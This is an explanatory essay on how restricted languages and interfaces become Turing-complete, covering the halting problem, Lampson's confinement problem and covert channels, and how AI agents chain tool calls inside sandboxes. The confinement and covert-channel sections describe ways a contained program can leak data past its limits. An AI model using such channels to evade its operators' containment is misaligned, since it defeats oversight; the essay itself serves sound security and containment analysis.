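# How Restricted Interfaces Become Fully Expressive, and What That Means for Containing AI Agents

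## What a restricted interface limits

A restricted interface is a language, file format or set of commands whose designers deliberately limited what a user can ask a system to do. Many configuration files, query languages and page templates began this way, and a good number of them later turned out to be able to express any program.

Suppose a mail service lets its users write only rules of the form "if the subject contains X, move the message to folder Y." The server's operator knows a good deal about every rule, including those the operator has never seen, without running them or trusting the people who wrote them. Every rule finishes, in a time that depends only on the lengths of the subject line and X. It affects only the message that has just arrived. It cannot send or delete mail, open a file, or remember anything until the next message comes in. The operator can also list every folder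 where a user's mail might end up by reading the Ys in that user's rules. If only the first matching rule applies, the operator can find rules that will never run because an earlier rule matches every message they would match.

*Sieve* (Showalter, 2001) defines a real language of this kind, for filters that run on mail servers where users may not run their own programs. The language had no variables, no loops and no way to call outside software, and the standard says that it is not Turing-complete, meaning that it cannot express some computations. The revised standard, *Sieve* (Guenther and Showalter, 2008), says only that the base language was not designed to be Turing-complete. The word "base" matters because extensions had begun to appear. *Sieve Email Filtering* (Homme, 2008) added variables, and *Sieve MIME Operations* (Hansen and Daboo, 2009) added a loop over the parts of a message.

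### Expressive power

The expressive power of a language is the range of computations it can describe. A Turing-complete language can express any computation that any computer can perform, given enough time and memory. Python, Java and C are all Turing-complete, so a program written in one can be translated into the others. According to Michaelson (2020), the main requirement is that a language can describe unbounded computations over unbounded values. A language that can't do both is not Turing-complete. Regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, describe only bounded computations. FORTRAN IV without files handles only numbers and arrays of bounded size.

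In a total language, every program finishes on every input. Karper (2013) builds a small total language called FOR in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*. Its only loop walks through a list that is fixed before the first pass, so the number of passes cannot grow while the loop runs. The list must be finite, since no program can build an infinite one in finite time, so every FOR program ends. FOR programs can still add, multiply, raise to powers, and test whether a number is prime. Karper then adds one statement, a loop that repeats while a condition holds. The resulting language, WHILE, is Turing-complete, and a single line of WHILE code can run forever.

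The guarantee that a FOR program always finishes doesn't limit how long it takes. A program can easily compute a huge number, build a list of that length, and loop over it, which could take billions of years. An operator who needs answers in a practical amount of time also needs a bound on running time.

Totality also prevents FOR programs from interpreting their own language. Karper proves this by contradiction, using a trick that returns below. If there were a FOR program, exec, that could take any FOR program and any input and return whatever that program would return, then someone could write a second FOR program, inverse, that takes a program, uses exec to compute what that program returns when given its own text as input, and returns the opposite truth value. When inverse is given its own text, it must return false if it returns true, and true if it returns false. It could escape the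 contradiction only by never returning, but FOR programs always return, so exec cannot exist. A language with these building blocks either cannot interpret itself or contains programs that never halt.

### What no checker can always decide

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. For programs in a Turing-complete language, the problem is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof. If a decision procedure existed, we could use it to write a program q that takes any program p and checks whether p would halt when given its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts at once. When run on its own text, q would then halt exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction,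 so no such procedure can exist.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not appear in Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with proving the halting problem undecidable. Turing proved that other questions were undecidable, including whether a program will ever print a given symbol, which is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

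*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) shows that the obstacle extends beyond halting. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Almost any question about a program's behaviour can depend on whether some calculation halts. For any calculation whose halting is in doubt, we can write a program that runs it, discards the result, and then outputs an address outside the company. This program outputs an outside address exactly if the calculation halts. A checker that could always tell whether a program outputs an outside address would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to properties such as "computes the payroll correctly"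 or "returns zero". It does not apply to "contains the word *redirect*", which is a property of the program's text that a text search can check.

Both theorems rule out only a checker that is always right, always gives an answer and works on every program in a Turing-complete language. Useful checkers are still possible if they drop one of these requirements.

Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Proving Program Termination*, restate the problem so that a tool may return "unknown" but must never be wrong, and argue that termination is then often provable. Their *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* describes a prover that handles program fragments of more than 20,000 lines, which they tried on device drivers. An operator can use such a tool as a conservative check by refusing any program it cannot prove safe, though this also turns away some harmless programs. For mail filters, Guenther and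 Showalter suggest a milder version that lets scripts run freely if analysis shows they are safe, blocks potentially problematic ones, and puts those it cannot classify under extra logging and audit.

An operator can also limit a program while it runs instead of predicting what it will do. For example, a timer can stop every program after ten seconds without determining which ones would have run forever. This is a runtime check, whereas the mail operator's inspection of rules in advance is a static check. Runtime checks are often simpler, but some rules cannot be enforced just by watching a program and stopping it.

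Language models have recently become good at guessing whether a program will halt. *CWM* (2025), which presents an open model for research on code, reports that this model and Qwen3 each answered about 94% of problems correctly on a preliminary termination test when allowed to reason first. But most of the programs in that test were not written to deceive a checker, and an attacker gets to choose the program. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) sets a stricter task, in which a model that predicts that a program may run forever must also supply a witness, a structured description of the endless execution. A witness that a separate tool can verify is more useful than a confident yes or no.

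A total language also doesn't make every question decidable. A FOR program can simulate any other program for n steps and report whether it has stopped by then. No algorithm can decide in general whether that FOR program reports "stopped" for some n, because that is the halting problem. The mail operator's knowledge came from a much tighter restriction than totality. Even though Sieve has no loops or variables, Guenther and Showalter call a full analysis of all possible scripts computationally infeasible, but they add that most real scripts can be analyzed this way.

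### Authority

A program's authority is what it can affect outside itself, such as files, networks, accounts and money. Authority is completely independent of what the program's language can compute.

A Python interpreter might run on a machine with no network connection, stored files or attached devices. The machine runs any program it receives for an hour, shows nobody the output, and then wipes itself. The interpreter is still as expressive as any programming language. Rice's theorem applies to the programs people send it, and the operator may not know what those programs do. This hardly matters, because their results never leave the machine.

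A web page might have a single button that wires $50,000 from a company's account to a fixed recipient. As a language, this interface has almost no expressive power, because the user can only press the button or not press it. A checker can analyse every possible "program" in it perfectly, but pressing the button still transfers the money.

Even a very simple Sieve script can do harm. The one-word script *discard* silently throws away every incoming message, and Guenther and Showalter worry that students who stay logged in at a public computer lab could return to find their filters changed to it. They also worry about *redirect*, which forwards mail. A script in the base language contains no loop, but the mail system can create one by returning forwarded mail to the same script, and if servers fail to detect this, the number of messages can grow exponentially. The standard therefore requires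 servers to detect message loops, let administrators cap the number of redirects in a script, and be able to log redirects. These requirements limit a script's authority, and they are still needed even though the language is so restricted.

More expressive power does not enlarge a program's authority, but it makes it harder to be sure how the program will use the authority it already has. An operator who can see exactly what a rule will do can judge it by the small part of its authority that it will use, but has to assume that an unpredictable program might use everything it can reach. More expressive power also gives whoever writes the program more ways to use that authority, such as acting only under certain conditions or trying one thing after another until something works.

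### Two arguments for restriction

The best-known argument for limiting expressive power comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) advises publishers to use the least powerful language suitable for the purpose, mainly to make information easier to reuse and secondarily for security. If someone publishes weather data in a plain declarative format, other people can tabulate it, average it, plot it or combine it with other data. If the same data is inside a Java applet, a search engine cannot tell that it is about weather, and people generally have to run the applet to find out what it does. The paper places languages on a range from descriptive ones, such as HTML and simple metadata, to Java, JavaScript and C. In between are languages that are Turing-complete but seldom used that way.

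On security, they claim only that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure and that problems in programs written in them are easier to find. According to *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of systems that turned out to be universal by accident, a weaker language can also make it possible to prove that programs terminate, that they use a bounded amount of resources, and that two implementations are equivalent. Proving equivalence has a commercial use, because a database can replace a slow query with a faster one only if both are known to give the same result.

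Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also acknowledge the weakness of their rule. A language that is too limited for the job encourages clumsy workarounds that bring back the complexity the restriction was meant to keep out. Much of the later history of restricted languages involves such workarounds.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. The most famous is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges needed for the job. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, but cannot print the list of everyone on a flight. Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs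 held it.

Another of the eight explains why security engineers prefer a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones. With a list of permitted actions, called an allowlist, everything else is refused or referred to a person. Both kinds of list will contain mistakes, but a mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something legitimate and a user soon complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and nobody may notice in normal use.

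Saltzer and Schroeder saw that permissions that can change are much harder to reason about than fixed ones. To find out whether a user called O'Hara can reach file X, one must check O'Hara's current access, whether O'Hara can change the access rules for X, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. The problem gets worse when running programs can request such changes for themselves.

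### Confinement and covert channels

The sealed Python machine was an idealisation, because a useful program has to receive data and return a result. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how much can leak out while such a program runs. He considered a customer who runs a service written by somebody else, such as a tax calculator, on confidential data. The customer can stop the service from reading anything beyond the data it needs. The confinement problem is to stop the service from passing that data on to the service's owner.

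In the more obvious leaks on Lampson's list, the service might store the customer's data and give it to the service's owner at the owner's next call, write it to a file the owner can read, or send a message. Less obviously, the service could encode a few bits of the data in the amount of the customer's bill, because the owner receives a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the pattern from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a path not intended to carry information. Later writers extended the term to include leaks through shared storage.

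Rice's theorem does not defeat Lampson's remedies because they do not depend on understanding the program. He observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program, which he thought quite impractical. A more workable rule lets it call programs that the customer trusts and confines every other program it calls. To limit leaks through the bill and the system load, the customer should decide in advance what bill and load the outside world will see, and the operating system should make the program match them, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious activity.

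Lampson conceded that this could take substantial resources and that a customer might prefer to limit a covert channel's capacity and accept a small leak. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply was more pessimistic. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that closing the storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, while closing covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably. Confinement in practice is therefore a matter of degree. The channel that returns the answer also stays open by design, because the customer wants the answer. If a person or another program acts on it, the confined program has some influence on the world, however well its other channels are closed.

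### Agents, tools and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes actions through software and reads the results. In the simplest setup, it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run one named function with given arguments. For example, an agent that tidies a mailbox might have a function that takes a message and a folder name and moves the message to that folder. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for describing such tools and connecting them to agents, so a developer can write a tool once and offer it to many agents.

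A single tool call is much like a rule in the mail filter. Software can read the function's name and arguments and refuse the call before it runs. But in a sequence of calls, the model reads each result, uses it to choose the next call, and continues for as long as the operator allows. The model therefore supplies the conditions, repetition and memory that the designers left out of the tool list. The list still limits what the agent has the authority to do, provided that each tool does only what its description says. For example, an agent that can only move messages cannot send one, though it may move them in patterns that nobody could have predicted.

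A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. It restricts the code's authority but not its expressive power, which is why sandboxes are usually used with agents that write and run their own programs. Few sandboxes are as bare as the sealed Python machine, because an agent normally needs some files, often a network connection, and sometimes a password or access key. Any program the agent writes gets the authority that these provide.

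## How few features make a small language universal

Karper's FOR language needed only an open-ended loop to become Turing-complete, or universal. It could already make choices based on stored data and hold lists of any length. A language is usually universal if it has conditional choice, loops with no preset limit, and unbounded storage.

Without choice, a program performs the same operations on every input. Without open-ended repetition, every program finishes, as in FOR. Without unbounded storage, a checker could in principle decide whether any program halts by running it for long enough. A machine whose entire state fits in b bits has only 2^b possible states, so if it is still running after 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

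Universality also depends on how the program can access its storage. With a single stack, it can reach only the item it added last, which is not enough even if the stack can grow without limit. Adding a second stack makes the machine universal, as a contributor to a 2020 online discussion of *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* pointed out. A queue, which a program reads from the front and extends at the back, is also enough.

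The features that make a language universal can be hard to recognise. The Z3, an early electromechanical computer, could only run fixed sequences of arithmetic operations, yet *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* counts it as universal. A program can use arithmetic to choose between two results by multiplying the one it wants by 1 and the other by 0, then adding them.

### A cyclic tag system by hand

A cyclic tag system is a tiny machine with all three ingredients. It has a string of 0s and 1s and a list of shorter strings, called productions. At each step it deletes the first bit of the string and, if that bit was 1, adds the current production to the end. It then moves on to the next production, going back to the top of the list after the last one. It halts when the string is empty.

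An example on the PostgreSQL wiki's *Cyclic Tag System* page uses the productions 110, 01 and 0000 and starts from the string 1.

| Step | String before | First bit | Current production | String after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 1 | 01 | 1001 |
| 3 | 1001 | 1 | 0000 | 0010000 |
| 4 | 0010000 | 0 | 110 | 010000 |
| 5 | 010000 | 0 | 01 | 10000 |
| 6 | 10000 | 1 | 0000 | 00000000 |

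Only 0s remain, so the machine deletes them one by one and halts after step 14. If its only production were 11 instead, the string would grow by one bit at every step and the machine would never halt. Other systems are much harder to predict. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) mentions one that has no more than four productions and whose behaviour looks random for the first million steps.

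*Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) summarises the proof that such systems are universal, which is a chain of simulations. It starts from a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A 2-tag system can simulate that machine, and a cyclic tag system can simulate the 2-tag system. Each system can reproduce everything the previous one does, so a cyclic tag system can run any program. People can therefore prove that a new language is universal by making it run one system already known to be universal, and they naturally pick a simple one.

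A cyclic tag system can simulate a 2-tag system, which works on a string of letters. At each step, the 2-tag system looks up the first letter in its rules, adds the string listed there to the end, and deletes the first two letters. If the letters are a, b and c, we can encode them as 100, 010 and 001. The cyclic tag system then needs six productions, which are the encoded rules for a, b and c followed by three empty strings. As it deletes the first letter's three bits, it reaches the 1 when that letter's rule is the current production, so it adds the right string. It reaches the second letter's 1 when the current production is empty, so it adds nothing. After six steps, it is back at the top of its list and has carried out one step of the 2-tag system.

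### Rule 110

Many demonstrations use Rule 110, which has even fewer visible features. It acts on a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and updates them all at once. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1. A 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. On a background of 0s, the cells 0001 become 0011, then 0111, then 1101.

Stephen Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal. Cook proved it in 2004, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, by using the rule to simulate cyclic tag systems. Patterns that travel along the row represent the bits and productions, and their collisions delete and add bits.

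The starting row takes a lot of preparation. It consists of repeated blocks, each more than 3,000 cells wide in Wolfram Science's example of one cyclic tag system. One pattern must repeat forever to the left of the input and another forever to the right, a condition that *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) calls weak universality. According to Esolang's *Rule 110* page, nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern. The original chain of simulations was also exponentially slow, but *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that later work by Neary and Woods helped reduce the slowdown to polynomial.

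### C++ templates and Java generics

C++ templates let a programmer write code once, such as a list, and have the compiler produce versions of it for numbers, text and other types. In 1994 Erwin Unruh circulated a small program that computed prime numbers during compilation and listed them in the compiler's error messages. *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* (Veldhuizen, 2003) sketches a proof that templates are universal, using an encoding of a Turing machine in them.

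Böhme and Manthey took a more direct route and built all computable functions from templates. To express a choice, a programmer writes a general template and a specialised version for a particular case, such as zero, and the compiler uses the specialised version where it fits. To express repetition, a template refers to itself. Nested types store numbers of any size, with `suc<suc<zero>>` representing 2. To read the result, they add a deliberately illegal conversion, which produces an error message containing the type that encodes it. Even if the compiler printed only "error", it would still have to do the calculation to determine the resulting type's size in memory.

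The committee that standardised C++ did not intend templates to be a programming language. In a 2001 paper quoted in the list *Unexpectedly Turing-complete*, Arch Robison named three features the committee had required of templates: the compiler creates versions on demand, it chooses among them by matching patterns, and templates may be recursive. He remarked that functional programmers would immediately recognise this as a programming language, but the committee only realised it later. Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates as Partial Evaluation* says these abilities have awkward syntax because they were accidental. Programmers adopted them anyway because they let scientific libraries offer convenient notation without running more slowly.

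In Java, the power comes from the subtyping rules, which determine whether one type can stand in for another. A function that only adds integers to a list can safely accept a list of integers or a list of numbers, which Java programmers express with the wildcard `? super Integer`. These wildcards reverse the subtype check, so to decide whether "list of ? super A" is a subtype of "list of ? super B", the compiler must decide whether B is a subtype of A.

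Grigore (2016), in *Java Generics are Turing Complete*, used these reversals to simulate a Turing machine. He wrote the two types being compared as a single line of class names, with the compiler's current position between them. Each check removes a name on one side, may put others in its place, and can reverse direction, so the position moves back and forth like the machine's head on its tape. The class declarations determine what happens at each name. The compiler keeps checking until it has an answer, and types can nest to any depth. The Java program passes the type check if and only if the simulated machine halts.

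Andrew Kennedy and Benjamin Pierce had shown in 2007 that subtype checking is decidable without the reversing feature. They had also found an undecidable type system, but it relied on a form of inheritance that Java forbids. Grigore showed that Java's subtype checking is undecidable even with that ban, which in his construction only ensures that the compiler never has two rules to choose between. He also applied the result in a tool that makes the Java compiler reject sequences of method calls that break a given grammar.

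### Recursive SQL

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, became universal through a feature its designers added on purpose. Before that, according to Grust's lecture slides *Advanced SQL*, every query finished, and a query on a table with r rows and c columns took time and memory of order r^c at most. SQL could not list all subsets of a table's rows, because there are 2^r of them.

The 1999 SQL standard added recursive queries. Hirn and Grust, in *A Fix for the Fixation on Fixpoints*, explain them as a loop. One query runs once and produces some rows. A second query runs on those rows, then on the rows it has just produced, and so on until it produces none. This is useful for following chains of connections, such as finding a machine's parts, the parts of those parts, and so on. Hirn and Grust report that only simple uses like this are common. But any query that uses recursion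 loses the guarantees of termination and polynomial running time, and the database cannot in general determine which recursive queries will finish.

Andrew Gierth's query on the PostgreSQL wiki runs the cyclic tag system in the table above in about 30 lines. Each row stores one bit and its position, so the string can grow until the database runs out of room. The recursive part carries out one step at a time, with a condition that adds the current production only if the first bit is 1. When the string is empty, the recursive part produces no rows and the query stops.

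### PowerPoint and CSS

Tom Wildenhain built a Turing machine in PowerPoint out of 1,600 animations and 700 shapes, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI, Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024). Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017) reports that he presented it at SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. The machine reads its program from simulated punch cards, and the shapes on the slide hold its data. Animations provide choice by changing the shapes and so changing which one responds to the next click. A person provides repetition by repeatedly clicking the only shape that responds.

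CSS is the language that sets the colours, fonts and layout of web pages. In early 2011 Eli Fox-Epstein presented a ten-by-ten grid of checkboxes in which CSS rules coloured each square by applying Rule 110 to the row above. A person then ticked the right boxes by following a fixed series of steps, so that the rules could colour the next row.

Many people cited this as proof that CSS was universal. *Duty calls*, a blog post signed "Jonas", pointed out that Fox-Epstein's rules were written for rows of ten squares and that rows of eleven would need different ones, whereas a Turing machine's rules must stay the same however long the input is. Fox-Epstein responded with a version that avoided the problem and published it with Jonas in *CSS3 proven to be turing complete*. *Duty calls* also says that browser developers had rejected a proposed addition to CSS partly because they worried that a Turing-complete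 CSS would bring endless loops and heavy memory use.

*CSS is Turing Complete*, a later project from after October 2022, requires less from the user, who only has to move the mouse pointer to a marked spot within the first five seconds and leave it there. Animations slide parts of the page under the pointer, which makes those parts change state. The project uses these changes to run a small Turing machine.

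In February 2026, Rebane's *x86CSS* removed the need for the pointer as well. The page runs C programs compiled for the 8086, a 1970s Intel processor, in Chrome and other browsers based on the same code. Its clock combines an animation with style queries, which let a CSS rule test the current value of another style setting. A short script makes the clock faster and more stable, but the programs still run with scripts turned off. Rebane used `if()` statements and custom functions, which were official CSS features by then.

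### Accidental and surprising universality

The writer Gwern, who maintains *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, distinguishes systems that are accidentally universal from those that are surprisingly so. Configuration formats, small special-purpose languages and text editors are typical accidental cases. Gwern thinks they almost always become universal without anyone intending it, so a new example rarely surprises him. Most games don't surprise him either, since many include a scripting language to help their developers. He reserves "surprising" for systems that seem unrelated to programming, though he grants that people will differ about which those are. One of his examples is `mov`, a processor instruction that only copies data. Someone used it to build a version of the game Doom that takes about seven hours to draw each frame.

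Gwern also lists features that should make a designer suspicious:

- Boolean logic, because anyone who can build "and", "or" and "not" may be able to build larger circuits.
- Substitution of any kind, including abbreviations, templates and search-and-replace.
- Cells that change according to their neighbours, such as those in a spreadsheet.
- Scripting interfaces, even ones that their designers have locked down.
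- Operations that take an unpredictable amount of time, because this suggests that they do different things with different data.

The worked examples explain two of these warning signs. A cyclic tag system only deletes text at one end and adds text at the other, so a format that can repeat a substitution on its own output is close to being one. Rule 110 is a row of cells that react to their neighbours. However, the warning signs are only a reason to look more closely, because a format that shows them may still lack one ingredient. The image format JPEG XL can run Rule 110 from a 50-byte file, but it appears to divide pictures into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which limits the storage. Fonts can replace one sequence of characters with another, much as a tag system does, but some font software forbids a rule from triggering itself or limits how deep the replacements can go.

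Gwern concludes that it is hard to write a useful system that is not universal. His catalogue includes some very unlikely universal systems, but it can't tell us how common they are, since it mostly collects cases where somebody succeeded in demonstrating universality.

### What a demonstration proves

Wildenhain's slides and the first CSS machines stop when the person stops clicking. Fox-Epstein and Jonas agreed that this was no objection, because the person follows a fixed sequence that a mechanical crank could perform. *CSS is Turing Complete* disagrees, pointing out that pencil and paper are also universal if a person does the work. The crank argument seems right mathematically, because a person who always has exactly one possible move makes no decisions. But whether a page needs those clicks matters a great deal to a browser maker, because a page with its own clock, like Rebane's, can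 compute forever unattended. Early constructions in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* also relied on people, who had to take every optional action, until a 2019 paper made all the moves compulsory.

Another problem with demonstrations that use Rule 110 is that the rule's starting row is infinite, while any file is finite. *Duty calls* suggests that a server could keep sending an endless page, but then the server would be supplying the storage.

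Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking none is Turing-complete, a point that *Turing Machine in SQL* makes about all practical demonstrations. This rarely helps in predicting what a program will do. Rebane's emulated processor has 1.5 kilobytes of memory by default, or 12,288 bits, so the memory alone has 2^12,288 possible states, a number with 3,700 digits. The brute-force halting check described earlier would eventually give the right answer, but it would take too long to be useful.

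None of these constructions gives a program new authority. Gierth's query can compute anything, but it can't open a network connection, and neither can a processor made of CSS rules. Several people in the *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* discussion objected to the catalogue's warnings on these grounds. One reply was that many programs already have network access and sensitive data they don't need, so an attacker who can run computations inside such a program may have everything an attack requires.

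### Exhausting a computer without universality

A language can also do damage when it is far from universal. XML, a widely used document format, lets an author define abbreviations, called entities, and use them inside later definitions. If each definition refers k times to the one before it, then n levels of definitions expand to k^n copies of the original text. With ten references at each of nine levels, less than a page of definitions expands to a billion copies. The expansion needs no choice or loops, and it always finishes if there is enough memory. A contributor to the same discussion named XML entity bombs and ZIP bombs, which are small compressed files that unpack to an enormous size, as notorious cases of harm from formats that are not Turing-complete.

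Limiting how deeply C++ templates can nest forces every chain of templates to end, but compilation can still take impractically long. The C++ committee allowed compilers to set such a limit and recommended that they support at least 17 levels. Veldhuizen then wrote a program of about a dozen lines that stays within 17 levels and makes the compiler create 5^17 templates, or 762,939,453,125. Replacing the 5 with a larger number can make the total as large as anyone likes. The blog post *C++ templates are turing complete* (2005) reports that the program took more than 24 hours to compile on a dual-processor machine.

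On 2 July 2019, a regular expression caused a large failure of this kind at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites. The expression was part of a new rule in the firewall that screens requests to those sites, and it could take a very long time to check. Processors across Cloudflare's network ran at full capacity, and visitors to many of the sites saw error pages for about half an hour.

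The trouble came from how the software searched for matches. To match a pattern that means "any text, then any text, then an equals sign", many programs try one way of dividing the input between the two "any text" parts, and if that fails, they try another. If the input has n characters and no equals sign, there are (n+1)(n+2)/2 possibilities to try just for matches that start at the first character, or about half a million for 1,000 characters. Other programs track all the possibilities at once and read the input a single time, so their running time grows only in proportion to the input's length. Whether a pattern like this causes serious problems therefore depends on the program that runs it.

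A few weeks earlier, Cloudflare's engineers had rewritten its firewall to use less processor time and had mistakenly removed a protection against regular expressions that used too much.

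## How user requests turn configuration and template languages into programming languages

Maintainers of configuration and template languages usually know what they are adding, unlike the C++ committee, which put a programming language into templates without noticing. A user asks for a feature because the language can't do a reasonable task, or can do it only clumsily. Once the feature exists, people build larger things with it and run into the next limit.

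### TeX

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, began TeX in 1977 to typeset his own books, and most mathematicians now write their papers in it or in systems built on it. In a transcript of an evening with him published by the Dutch TeX users' group (NTG, 1996), he recalled thinking that only he and his secretary would use it. To design the system, he collected five printed pages of examples covering every kind of typesetting in one volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* and wrote down what he would like to type to produce them. To turn that input into printed pages, he needed macros, abbreviations that TeX replaces with longer text.

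The macro language grew during 1978. In *Questions and Answers with Prof. Donald E. Knuth* (1996), a transcript of a session in Prague, Knuth credits this mainly to Terry Winograd, who was writing a book on English grammar and wanted to push macros much harder than Knuth did. Knuth's *The Errors of TeX* (1989) includes a dated log of his changes to the program, sometimes with the name of the person who prompted them. These entries made TeX more like a programming language:

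| Date | Change | What authors could now do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1978 | The page counter becomes a set of general counters | Count anything |
| 20 November 1978 | Counters can change by any amount, not just 1 | Add numbers |
| 28 November 1978 | `\xdef`, suggested by Winograd | Add to a macro's stored text |
| 22 February 1979 | `\ifpos` | Act according to whether a number is positive |
| 23 March 1980 | `\open` and `\send` | Write to files |
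| 25 March 1980 | `\newname`, soon renamed `\let` | Give a command a second name |
| 13 June 1980 | Deeper recursion, suggested by Jim Boyce's chess macros | Repeat a macro many more times |
| 13 July 1981 | `\ifx` | Compare two macros |

Winograd's `\xdef` made it possible to add to the text stored in a macro. Suppose an author keeps a list of names in a macro called `\names` and wants to add Smith. Redefining `\names` as "`\names`, Smith" doesn't work, because TeX would endlessly replace `\names` with text that contains `\names`. `\xdef` makes the replacements before it stores the new text, so the macro then holds the old names followed by Smith. This lets a macro serve as storage that grows while TeX processes the document.

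Boyce had written macros that drew chess positions. When a TeX macro calls another macro, or itself, TeX records its place in the unfinished text so that it can return there. It did this even when no text remained, and it had limited space for these records. Knuth changed TeX to discard the unneeded ones. A macro that ended by calling itself could then repeat for much longer, which brought TeX closer to the open-ended loop that WHILE has and FOR lacks.

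It is hard to say which of these changes made TeX universal, or whether it already was. The log records a simple test in June 1978, and a macro language with tests and macros that can refer to themselves is already close to universal. Each change fixed a specific annoyance for one person, and none looks like a decision to turn a typesetting system into a programming language.

Knuth added the file commands in March 1980, along with about ten other changes, at what his log calls an "extend-TEX-for-the-eighties party". Unlike counters and tests, which add only expressive power, these commands also give a document more authority, because they let it write files. Authors had good reasons to want them. For example, TeX learns the page numbers for a table of contents only by laying out the pages, so it writes them to a file and reads the file on the next run.

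Knuth's own accounts support only a mild version of the view, which people sometimes express, that he was a reluctant designer who gave in to his users. He told NTG that he was convinced only later to make TeX more general, and that the American Mathematical Society was among the first to persuade him. But he also held a two-hour meeting every Friday where visitors from all over the world could comment, and he tried to work their ideas in. Leslie Lamport and Mike Spivak, who were writing large macro packages for other people, told him what they needed from TeX. Knuth also thought of improvements himself, about one every four pages while typesetting some 500 pages of his own book.

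Knuth resisted the idea that macros should do everything. He said in Prague that although a macro language is Turing-complete, using it for every job is silly when changing the program is so much easier. He had built places into TeX's source code where a programmer could attach extensions, and he expected every publishing house to employ someone who would make a special version for a Bible or an encyclopaedia. This happened much less often than he expected. He told NTG that people probably cared more about being able to exchange their work, since nobody else has your modified program. A macro can be sent with the document and works for anyone who has TeX. Users therefore have a strong reason to want new features in the shared language, even when a private change to the software would be simpler.

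The log of the first version of TeX lists 519 changes. Knuth marked about 60 of them with a G, his code for an addition to what TeX could do, and most of those concern typography rather than programming, such as new units of length or control over spacing. He then rewrote the whole system. In an interview published by Web of Stories, he says the new version, TeX82, changed many things that users had found awkward and added features they needed.

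After that, Knuth decided to stop adding features to TeX. At Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, four programmers had improved the operating system every day, and it crashed so often that he wrote the first draft of the TeX manual while waiting for it to come back. When the money ran out, three of them left, and the fourth could only maintain the system. Knuth found he could then get a great deal done. He concluded that TeX, too, would be more useful if it stopped changing, and from then on he altered it only to avert potential disasters. Other people put new features into successors such as e-TeX and Omega.

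### Wikipedia's templates

A Wikipedia template is a page of text that the site's software, MediaWiki, inserts into other pages. Typing `{{citation needed}}` in an article produces the note "[citation needed]". A template can also have blanks, called parameters, so an editor can supply an author, title and year and get a formatted citation.

A template that only fills in blanks works until a value is missing. A citation with no page number, for example, should also leave out the "p." To do that, the template has to check whether there is a page number, and early templates had no command for that.

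One workaround relied on the site's style sheet, which hid any text labelled `hiddenStructure`. An editor could write a template that added the page number to the end of that label. If the page number was missing, the label stayed `hiddenStructure` and the browser hid the text. If the page number was 12, the label became `hiddenStructure12`, which the style sheet had no rule for, so the text appeared. The hidden text was still in the page, though, so anyone whose software ignored the style sheet saw or heard it.

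In 2006 the MediaWiki developer Tim Starling wrote ParserFunctions, an extension that gave editors conditionals and arithmetic in place of workarounds. *Wikimedia Proves Greenspun's Tenth Law*, a blog post from the same year, describes its writers' alarm at finding control structures in what they had taken for a page-formatting language. They also found that templates could insert other templates recursively, and guessed that this was enough to make the language universal. They didn't prove it, and MediaWiki restricted recursion by preventing templates from including themselves and limiting how deeply they could nest. Editors therefore had conditionals and arithmetic but no convenient loop.

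Jarry1250 (2012) reported in *Why "Lua" is on everybody's lips, and when to expect MediaWiki 1.19*, an article for Wikipedia's newsletter, that complicated templates were straining the servers and that copying them between wikis was slow and error-prone. People had long recognised that loops, arrays and a full set of text functions would make templates much simpler, but they had put off adding a real programming language because they worried about privacy, security and memory use. After years of occasional discussion, they now agreed on Lua, a small language best known for scripting games.

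Readers who commented on the article mostly welcomed the change. One pointed to a set of nested conditions that looked like deliberately obfuscated code. Another, David Gerard, called ParserFunctions a horrible programming language. He described Turing-completeness as "a sort of curse" because people who have one tool that can do anything will use it for everything.

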